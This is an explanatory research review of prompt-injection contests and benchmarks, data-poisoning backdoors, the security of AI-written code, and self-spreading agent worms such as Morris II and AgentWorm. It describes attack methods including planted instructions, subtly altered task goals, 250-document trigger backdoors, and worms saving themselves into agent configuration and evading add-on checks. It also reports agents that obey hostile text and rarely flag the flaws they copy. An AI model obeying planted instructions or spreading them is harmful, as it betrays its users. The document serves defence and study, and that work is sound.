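Contests test AI systems against inventive people who have time and a prize to win. In spring 2025, Zou and colleagues ran one in which participants made 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report on a later contest, which Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

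Participants found successful attacks against every model, including the most resistant, Opus 4.5, which failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas. The company that trained a model was a better predictor of its resistance than its score on a test of scientific knowledge, which predicted little. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too, succeeding in 44% to 81% of reruns against each one, but none of the attacks collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

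Gray Swan later turned contest attacks into a fixed test. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, 1,804 attacks against that model succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant competitor, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most other companies' models. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. In about a quarter of the runs, a filter designed for other dangers passed the request to an older Claude model, so the score reflects the product more than the model alone. Fable 5.1 was about equally resistant with and without this switch.

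The improvement extends to cheaper models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that model matching or beating Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but also describes a new weakness. *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (Digital Matters, 2026) identifies this as text that users paste in themselves. An employee could expose the model to such an attack by copying a stranger's email into the chat window.

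A model's score can also change even if the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. The Fable 5.1 card, published after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, gives 4.8% for the same model. Part of the change may come from the filters that Anthropic now keeps on during testing, but the added attacks mean that the two scores come from what are in effect different tests.

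In early 2026, a comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published attack success rates for up to 200 attempts and results with its safeguards on and off, while OpenAI and Google had published neither. Much of the evidence on their models therefore comes from outside researchers, and it is less encouraging.

*INFUSE* (2026), a test of models from several companies, found that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with no steady improvement from one model to the next. The success rate was 26.3% against OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and weaker model. Attacks can also do damage without succeeding. Only 8.4% succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75% to 53% when hostile text was present.

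The newest models can still do badly in unfamiliar settings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots, using models that included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort. Attacks that planted instructions in emails, supplier updates and software output succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. These percentages match nine or ten successes out of 11, so the number of cases was probably very small. Even so, nine successes in 11 would be practically impossible if the true rate were near 0.1%, so a good score on office tasks may not carry over to machinery.

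### Subtler goals

Most tests check whether an attacker can make an agent do something unrelated to its task. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models had learned to reject such obvious attacks but might still accept a small change to the task itself, such as putting the wrong starting time in an announcement or sending a regular payment as 51 instead of 50.

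They used a language model to generate such goals from correct answers and checked that each goal was wrong or harmful. They gave the attacker three attempts and excluded errors that the agent also made without an attack. The table shows their AgentDojo results.

| Model | Standard attacker goals | Task done wrongly | Harmful result close to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
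| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

These models look nearly immune to attacks with the standard goals, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 14 times as often against attacks with subtler ones. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o, which followed 30% of instructions to override its task and 100% of those to falsify the content.

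Some of this gap matters little, because many of the induced errors would not benefit an attacker, and the rates for harmful results are much lower. Gong and colleagues also had the correct answer to work from, which a real attacker may not have, and they ran most of the models with little or no reasoning. But a firm that uses an agent to read contracts or prepare payments may lose more from a plausible wrong figure than from an obviously absurd reply.

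### What defences achieve

**Training** teaches a model to ignore instructions in outside text. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model trained specifically for this. When Gong and colleagues gave it documents to summarise or answer questions about, it obeyed 3.2% of standard attacks within three attempts, but 36.7% of attacks that asked for a subtly wrong answer. The training seems to have taught it to recognise a type of attack more than to tell instructions from data.

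**Filters and warnings** did almost nothing to protect the small models in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The six defences tested included a warning in the prompt, blocked keywords, rewording of the outside text and a second model as judge. Attacks on Qwen3-14B succeeded 82% of the time without any defence and 83% to 89% with each of the six. A stronger judge might do better, but adding a warning to a small model's prompt would probably give a firm little protection.

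Zhu and colleagues had more success with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The probes caught between 86% and 100% of hijackings, depending on the model, with the threshold set so that 5% of normal cases raised a false alarm. The researchers trained and tested the probes on the same four types of attack, so it is unclear how well they would detect a new type.

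Anthropic uses probes in many of its products to check tool results before the model acts on them. Claude Code also has an automated check on outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both checks.

Permission limits operate outside the model. Hao and Tan changed their MCP servers to accept only approved destinations and to check sensitive values, which took an average of 27 lines of code per server. Attack success fell from 33% to zero in the email task and from 75% to 50% in the cryptocurrency task, but rose from 8% to 25% in the document task. With only 36 runs per task, chance may explain part of these changes. In another small test, an image gave the attacker's address as the destination for a message. The agent used that address in all five runs on the original server. In five runs on the improved server, it never used the address but still sent its message.

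Some systems defend against prompt injection by **separating instructions from data**. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the outside text but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any use the rules forbid. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

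Wang and colleagues argue that such tests overstate how well isolation works, because in most of them the user's request already contains everything the agent needs to know about what to do. Real tasks often require the agent to act on what it finds, such as the instructions in a project's configuration file, and a design that ignores all instructions in retrieved material cannot do that. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds, and none was secure, useful and fast at once. Those that controlled the agent's actions could triple the amount of computing needed or refuse so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

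### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops known attacks can still fail against attacks designed for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using automated search and human contestants to tailor attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The 12 defences relied on prompting, training, filtering or hidden checks. None was a design like CaMeL, whose protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

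Wang and colleagues found a likely cause in the research literature. Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 14 used automated methods to improve the hostile text, but researchers still tested defences mostly against fixed, hand-written examples.

Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% doesn't overturn this finding, because Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks for having worked across several models, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's card, models that have been contest targets usually do worse on the test because participants fitted their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of the comparison, which makes it fairer but removes the cases that most resemble an attack by a determined attacker. Similarly, Claude Code's automated check stopped every attempt in the commissioned test but not Rehberger's later attack.

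Some evidence suggests that newer models resist attacks better, even when the attacks adapt to them. *Divide and Inject* (2026) uses an automated search that keeps improving its attacks on a model. These attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1 in 70% of email tests and 89% of Slack tests, compared with 37% and 0% against the recent GPT-5.6 Luna. An attacker would now need more skill and more attempts in some settings, but more than a third of attacks on a firm's email-reading agent could still succeed.

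### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far target a finished model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied attacks during training in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents to the training data that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. They were trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

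About 250 poisoned documents, which anyone could publish as web pages, were enough to create the backdoor at every model size tested, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not form reliably. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean millions of documents.

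When the trigger appeared, the model produced only gibberish. It did not leak data, write unsafe code or follow an attacker's orders, and without the trigger it worked normally. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the team also got models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

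Nobody has shown that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in one of today's largest models, or that the behaviour would survive later safety training. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters and later get the trigger into the model's input. The trigger may be easy to deliver if the model is running as an agent that reads web pages or mail.

### From a success rate to harm

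Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest could see the whole conversation before the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much about a stranger's assistant, so the researchers treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. An attacker who can send several messages and adjust them to the replies might succeed more often, but the contest did not test this.

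Tests that give a model hostile text also miss attacks that use another route. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of the attacks, from Manifold Security, targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension never checked whether a user's click was real, so another extension in the same browser could fake one and start a built-in Claude task that read the user's email, documents and calendar. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still have carried out the task, because the request appeared to come from its user.

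Even an accurate success rate is not enough to estimate the expected harm, which also depends on how much hostile text reaches agents, what those agents can access and how soon someone notices. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, one in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of hostile documents succeed. There would be about one successful attack every 1,000 days on one such agent, and about 1,000 a day across a million of them. Cutting either the share of documents that are hostile or their success rate by a factor of 100 would reduce the total to about ten a day.

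## Experiments on the security of code written by AI

A firm can stop an attack on its AI assistant by switching the assistant off, but flaws in the code it wrote will remain. Suppose a clinic uses a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and edits software, to build its booking website. The finished site contains no AI, but if the agent left a gap that lets strangers read patient records, an attacker can exploit it years later with techniques older than language models. Even after a better model is released, the clinic will remain exposed until someone finds and closes the gap.

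Coding agents are already in heavy use. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code, and a 2026 JetBrains survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily at work. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts AI's share at roughly half of committed code (code saved to a project's shared record) in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. The accompanying press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (Veracode, 2026), leaves out that condition, so its figure appears to cover all organisations. All three companies sell AI or programming products, and none of the figures measures how closely people checked the code.

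The effect on security depends on how many flaws agents add and remove, compared with the people who would otherwise have done the work.

### The same task in good and bad surroundings

Before writing code, a coding agent usually reads a project's existing files to see how similar tasks were done. This helps the new code fit in, but the existing code may have security flaws. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy such flaws by giving them the same task twice and changing only the security of the surrounding code.

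Their more realistic experiment used open-source projects in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. This may crash the program or give an attacker control of it. The researchers started with CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known memory flaws, each with its official fix and an input that triggers the flaw. They found 253 flaws whose fix changed a single function and whose project had similar code elsewhere. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20, from five projects.

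For each fixed flaw, the researchers cut out the code around the fix and wrote a short description of what the missing part should do, without mentioning the flaw. They then made two versions of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the safety check and one in which it didn't. After the agent filled the gap, they rebuilt the program and ran it on the input that triggers the flaw. An attempt succeeded if the program built and the input did not trigger the flaw.

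Sun and colleagues tested five models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. Each model had five attempts at each task, or 100 attempts in each condition. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was not. That gap of 49 percentage points was the widest. The narrowest was 25 points, and the average was 35.4. The paper prints these gaps with a percent sign, but they are percentage points.

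In the other, more controlled experiment, Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The 96 tasks consisted of 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. Each model worked either in an empty project or in one that already contained up to five finished applications, which it did not need for the task. Compared with the empty project, insecure existing applications lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

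Insecure surrounding code, compared with secure surrounding code, had an effect between four and five times as large in the C and C++ projects (35.4) as in the web backends (7.8). The paper's summary makes the difference look tenfold because it pairs 35.4 with 3.4, a backend figure that compares insecure neighbouring applications with none. A likely reason for the larger effect in C and C++ is that agents had to read the surrounding code to complete those tasks, whereas the neighbouring web applications were only examples.

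The 35.4-point gap probably overstates the effect on an average piece of code. Every task came from a place in a codebase where developers had already made a dangerous mistake and where there was similar code to copy. The researchers also edited that similar code to be either secure or insecure, while many real projects contain a mix of both. Still, all five models did worse when the surrounding code was insecure, even though the agents were given no hint that they should imitate anything.

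The agents seem to have copied particular flaws rather than written less secure code in general. The effects were small and inconsistent when the neighbouring web applications contained only types of flaw that could not occur in the new application. A firm that knows which flaws are in its old code can therefore check new code for the same ones.

### What instructions and reviews change

Many software teams want new code to match the old. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's existing structure and style, the gaps in the C and C++ experiment widened to between 39 and 55 percentage points. Warning agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them to follow good security practice, narrowed the gaps to between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt when the surrounding code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it was insecure.

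In the backend tasks, agents given the warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made agents rely less on all existing code, whether secure or not.

The researchers then took flawed C and C++ programs by GLM 5.3, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and asked each model whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers asked instead why the model had written the code that way, in 76.5% of answers the models cited similar code elsewhere that had the same kind of flaw. A model's account of its own output may be wrong, but the paired experiment supports this explanation, because it changed only the surrounding code.

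The models rarely warned of a flaw without being asked. Opus 5.5 did so at the end of its work for 11.8% of flawed programs and Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did. A firm could catch many flaws by adding a review step after the agent has finished. But the test covered only flawed programs, so it doesn't show how often a model would report a flaw in sound code.

Sun and colleagues worry that later agents will imitate each copied flaw in turn, so that a project's least careful contributor sets the standard for even the best agents. Such copying would add to the stock of flaws described earlier. But agents also imitated secure code, so repairing an old function gives later agents a better example. The experiments covered only one round of coding, so they cannot show whether a project's security would improve or worsen over hundreds of rounds. That would depend partly on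 how secure the code was when agents began working on it.

### Programs written from scratch

Benchmarks test what models write when there is no existing code to copy. *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on 392 tasks, which were to build 28 web backends in each of 14 programming frameworks. The researchers ran ordinary tests to see whether each program worked, then attacked it to see whether it was secure. Even the leading models of the time rarely wrote programs that both worked and withstood the attacks. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a program that withstands every attack may still have flaws the attacks missed, so the scores are upper limits on security.

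Writing such tests by hand is slow, and models may have seen published ones in training. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the tasks, tests and attacks instead, for under $4 a task. A manual check of 71 of the attacks found one unsound. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct and secure programs for 60% of the original tasks but only 36% of the new ones, and 25% of the hardest group. About 83% of its programs for the new tasks worked, so more than half of the working programs had a flaw an attacker could exploit.

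Part of the drop from 60% to 36% comes from stricter testing. When von Arx and colleagues tried their generated attacks on programs written for the original tasks, the attacks exposed more than twice as many insecure programs as the human-written ones had. The original benchmark had therefore overstated how secure the models' code was.

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and repairing software flaws, has repeatedly tested the security of AI-written code since 2025. That year it gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, and the models introduced a flaw in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). In July 2026 the company reported that models passed 56% of its tests on average, compared with 55% in its first report. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68%. A model's size and special training for coding made little difference,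 but models that reason before answering did slightly better than others (56% against 51%).

Veracode has a commercial interest in these results and recommends its own products as the remedy in its press release. The 56% figure also combines results from every model the company has tested, so it would rise only slowly even if new models were much better. But six of the latest 11 models scored between 50% and 53%, which gives little sign of such an improvement.

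Pass rates varied widely by type of flaw. Veracode reports that models passed 87% of tests on choosing encryption methods and 83% of those on SQL injection. They passed only 15% of tests on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, and 12% of those on log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a system's records. Protection against SQL injection follows a standard pattern that a model can learn. Preventing cross-site scripting requires tracking where a visitor's text will end up, which a short coding task may not show.

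### Whether newer models write safer code

These results differ on whether newer models write more secure code. On von Arx and colleagues' new tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% and the older Sonnet 3.7 about 28%, a modest improvement. Veracode found almost no change in a year. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) scanned Python programs written by four Claude models and found more problems in the first drafts of Sonnet 5 than in those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The test used only 26 short tasks, and a scanner's finding is not always a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

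How developers use models may matter more than how old the models are. Veracode gave the models it tested no tools and didn't ask them for secure code. Sun and colleagues found that one sentence asking agents to follow good security practice substantially improved the backends they wrote on their own. Recent models can often write secure code when the request mentions security, but by default they often don't, perhaps because most people who ask for a program are satisfied if it works. Getting better at finding flaws hasn't solved this. In the review test, GPT-6 Astra identified its own mistakes more often than the other two models identified theirs, but all three had copied the mistakes into their code.

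### Code that people have reviewed

Laboratory tests evaluate an agent's first answer, but professional developers usually check and edit code before using it. Early studies of people working with an AI assistant produced conflicting results.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had students write a small program in C and found that AI assistance made little difference to the rate of serious security bugs. The studies set different tasks, which may partly explain why their results differ. Both tested assistants that suggested pieces of code while a person did most of the programming. Today's agents can complete a whole task, so these results provide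 little evidence about the security of code that agents write.

Later studies looked at code in public projects. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched code published up to the end of 2025 for comments in which developers credited an AI tool. They matched the credited code with code of similar size from the same projects, written before the first sign of AI use, and ran a scanner on both. The AI-written code produced 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines and the human-written code 13.56. Much of the difference came from harmless clutter such as unused code. The rate of high-risk alerts was almost identical, at 0.514 for AI-written code and 0.52 for human-written code.

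*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared changes that AI agents and people proposed to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. A search for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' proposals and 4.6% of people's. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its typical proposal was more than nine times as long as a person's and so had more room for a mistake. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

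These are the best results for AI-written code, and they come from real projects. If they hold generally, replacing human code with the same amount of AI code would leave software about as secure as before. The results have two main weaknesses. Scanners and pattern searches miss many flaws, especially those that depend on what a program is supposed to do. Human review also probably explains part of the results, because the code Mao and colleagues studied had already become part of a project, and developers may have corrected it first. Sun and colleagues point out that agents now produce more code than people can review, so results from 2025 may not describe projects whose owners accept most of that code without reading it.

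### Agents that repair code

Agents can also remove flaws, including ones that people left in code. To test this, Surikov scanned the programs that the four Claude models had written, sent each model a list of the problems with advice on fixing them, and scanned the repaired version. The table shows the average number of scanner findings per program when the advice included the scanners' results.

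| Model | Findings in first draft | Findings after repair | Repairs that added a new type of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.48 | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 21.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.62 | 17.7% |

Repair improved the results of every model and brought the weakest close to the strongest. The repair advice came from the same scanners used to measure the results, so part of the gain may have come from code that passes the scanner without being safer. Someone also has to check the repaired code again because of the new findings.

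Combining these results with Sun and colleagues' gives a rough estimate of the effect of a review step. Suppose 100 programs each contain a serious flaw and the agent identifies 70 of them on review. If it repairs all 70 but adds a new problem in a fifth of the repairs, 30 old flaws and 14 new problems remain. One review would thus reduce the total by more than half and take little human time. The new problems may be less serious, and a second review would catch some of them.

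Agents already help repair flaws in software that people use. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub, which tell users about a flaw and often link to its fix. They found 469 advisories whose fixes showed signs of AI involvement, after removing 29 cases in which a person shared a name with an AI tool. In 448 of them, the record of the fix credited an AI tool directly, though this doesn't prove that the tool wrote the important lines. Of the 469 flaws, 200 were high severity and 49 critical.

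Most of these advisories date from 2026. GitHub published 10,492 reviewed advisories that year up to 23 September, so less than 5% of them show visible AI involvement. The true share is probably higher, since developers don't always credit their tools.

### Mathematical proof

Testing can find flaws in a program but cannot prove that none remain. Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws by proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified for every permitted input. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

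The project began with existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether they crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software converted each test into a mathematical statement that no input up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement for Rocq, a program that checks every step and rejects faulty proofs, so nobody needs to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs total about 180 million lines, far more than people could write or read.

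A proof attempt fails if the program has a bug, so the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that other programs use to read structured documents. Fixing a shared library can protect every program that includes it, if the developers of those programs install the new version.

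The proofs cover only the library code that tests reach from 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 type found in most PCs and servers.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete Linux program of a common kind on x86 processors. Like Anthropic's proofs, it deals with the compiled program, which is the form a computer runs, so it would also catch an error introduced when the programmer's code was compiled.

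Proofs of this kind are a strong answer to the memory errors in Sun and colleagues' C and C++ experiment, because they rule out such errors in the code they cover. If their cost keeps falling, developers could require a new proof with every change. This would protect software better than asking the agent to be careful, because an agent that copied an unsafe pattern could not complete the proof.

The clinic's website can show one patient's records to another without crashing, so a proof that it cannot crash would not reveal this fault. A proof that did would need an exact statement of who may see which record, and owners of ordinary business software seldom write such rules down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses flaws of this type, in which a program breaks the unstated rules of how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect these flaws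 because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

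## Experiments on attacks that spread between AI agents

Tests on single agents cannot show whether an agent worm would spread, because an agent that obeys a hostile instruction may not pass it on in a form that makes the next agent obey. Researchers have tested spread between agents directly since 2024, at first in purpose-built settings and in 2026 with software that people use.

An agent worm spreads as ordinary text between agents that already exchange messages, so it doesn't need to break into computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, in which a language model breaks into one computer after another.

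### Early demonstrations

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) pointed out that a prompt in an email could act as a worm, and showed a language model preparing copies of it for a user's contacts. The mail system was a mock-up, and the researchers supplied its responses.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a working worm called Morris II, named after the internet worm of 1988. Their email assistant saved every message in a searchable store and looked up related ones whenever it wrote a reply. If it looked up a message containing the worm's instructions, the model could copy them into the reply, along with personal details from other emails. The recipient's assistant then saved that reply. Because the instructions were copied only into replies, the worm could spread only after someone wrote to an infected user.

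When the assistant looked up more old emails, its search found the hostile message more often, but the model copied the instruction less reliably. With Google's Gemini Pro and 5 to 15 emails, the model always copied the instruction when it was present, but the search found the message only 5% to 10% of the time. With 20 to 30 emails, the worm spread about once in every two to five replies. With 35 or more, copying became so unreliable that the rate fell to about one in ten.

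The researchers wrote the assistant themselves, ran it on virtual machines on their laptops and used 50 emails from one author's account. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later version used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and about one in five generated emails infected a new assistant. At that rate, an outbreak would grow only if an infected assistant wrote to more than five uninfected ones before someone cleaned it. The experiment shows that such a worm is feasible, but most email users have some correspondents without an assistant that saves, searches and answers mail automatically.

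*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. In each pair, one agent chose a picture from its album and sent it with a question, and the other saved the picture. The researchers computed a picture that made agents both choose it and produce a preset harmful text. Each agent asked questions in half the rounds on average, so k in the SIS model is one half and R0 is β/(2γ). Agents recovered when newer pictures pushed the harmful one out of their albums.

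The attack infected nearly all the agents within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's summary describes an attack that starts from a single agent, but in the million-agent run the researchers planted the picture in 1,024 agents to save computing power. By their equation, starting with one would have taken at least 14 more rounds. That is still fast, but conditions were close to ideal for a worm. Most runs used copies of one model, every agent saved every picture it received, and the attacker could use 512 recorded chats from a similar system. When the researchers allowed only very small changes to the picture, some outbreaks stalled. Ordinary text and image injections infected no agents.

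In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari tested text-based attacks on chains of agents that passed work along and on a simulated town in which up to 50 agents held random conversations. In chains where agents saw only their predecessors' messages, an instruction that copied itself could travel down the chain, while one that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent.

In the town, the infection reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns, but only after the researchers added text that made the agents' memory system rate the instruction as highly important. Without that text, the infection died out after three turns because other memories displaced the instruction. The researchers also started the infection artificially, by replacing one agent's standing instructions.

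Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, saw no spread between agents in a very small test with an older model. One agent in a group chat revealed a secret, and the other two did not repeat it. The secret came with no instruction to pass it on, so the result shows only that agents don't repeat everything they read.

### A worm on widely used software

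Experiments in these settings did not show whether a worm could spread through a product that people had installed. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *AgentWorm* with unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. They ran the copies, each with its own files and configuration, on one machine in a private network and connected them through a relay that imitated a chat service.

In each trial, the worm used one of three routes to a new agent: a link to a web page, a recommendation to install an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. It also carried one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, or fetching further orders. The experiment included 50 trials of each combination of route and task on each of five models, for a total of 2,250.

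A trial succeeded only if the victim saved the instruction in its own configuration, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and passed the instruction on during a later, harmless conversation. The infected agent had up to three attempts at each victim, and each attempt could last up to eight turns of conversation. The table shows the share of trials that succeeded.

| Model | Web page | Add-on package | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
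|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

Attacks worked best through add-on packages, probably because agents normally follow setup instructions when installing one. GLM-5 resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted nine in ten add-ons. A model's caution towards strangers' messages is therefore a poor predictor of how it treats software from a marketplace.

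Some agents spread the worm without doing its harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 saved the instruction in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the task in only 48%. An owner who watched only for harmful commands would miss some of these agents. The agents never removed the instruction themselves. In all 90 trials of a separate set, it was still there after five restarts.

Zhang and colleagues then let the worm travel from agent to agent for up to five hops, in 30 chains for each route. Chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web pages 4.1, because each new agent fetched the same unchanged file. Chains of direct messages averaged 3.0 hops, because each infected agent had to write the message out again and its model paraphrased it. An order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and exact instructions became vague. The success rate per hop was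 74% for direct messages and 96% for add-ons. If those rates held at every hop, 22% of direct-message chains and 82% of add-on chains would complete all five.

The five-hop chains used Minimax-M2.5, the model that obeyed most often, so they probably represent a bad case. They show that an infection can survive several generations, but because they passed the worm to one agent at a time, they don't show how many agents each infected agent would reach.

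An adapted version of the worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed assistant. It succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes checks add-ons for suspicious patterns and loads their full text only when needed. The check blocked the original harmful tasks but not reworded ones.

### What stopped the worm

Written warnings reduced the worm's success rate but did not stop it. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of instructions from OpenClaw's user community on four models, against which the worm had succeeded 65% of the time on average. General advice to be careful lowered the rate to 55%, a rule to treat outside text as data lowered it to 53%, and an explicit ban on changing configuration files at an outsider's request lowered it to 37%. Once the worm had saved itself, its text was in the same trusted file as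 the warning, and the model often followed the more specific of the two.

OpenClaw's own controls were stronger. Restricting the commands an agent may run stopped all the harmful tasks, but agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, only slightly less than before. Sandboxing, which runs the agent's tools in a disposable container, stopped the worm completely. Any change to the agent's configuration disappeared with the container, so nothing remained to start the next infection. To get around this, an attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the sandbox itself, and the study did not test such attacks.

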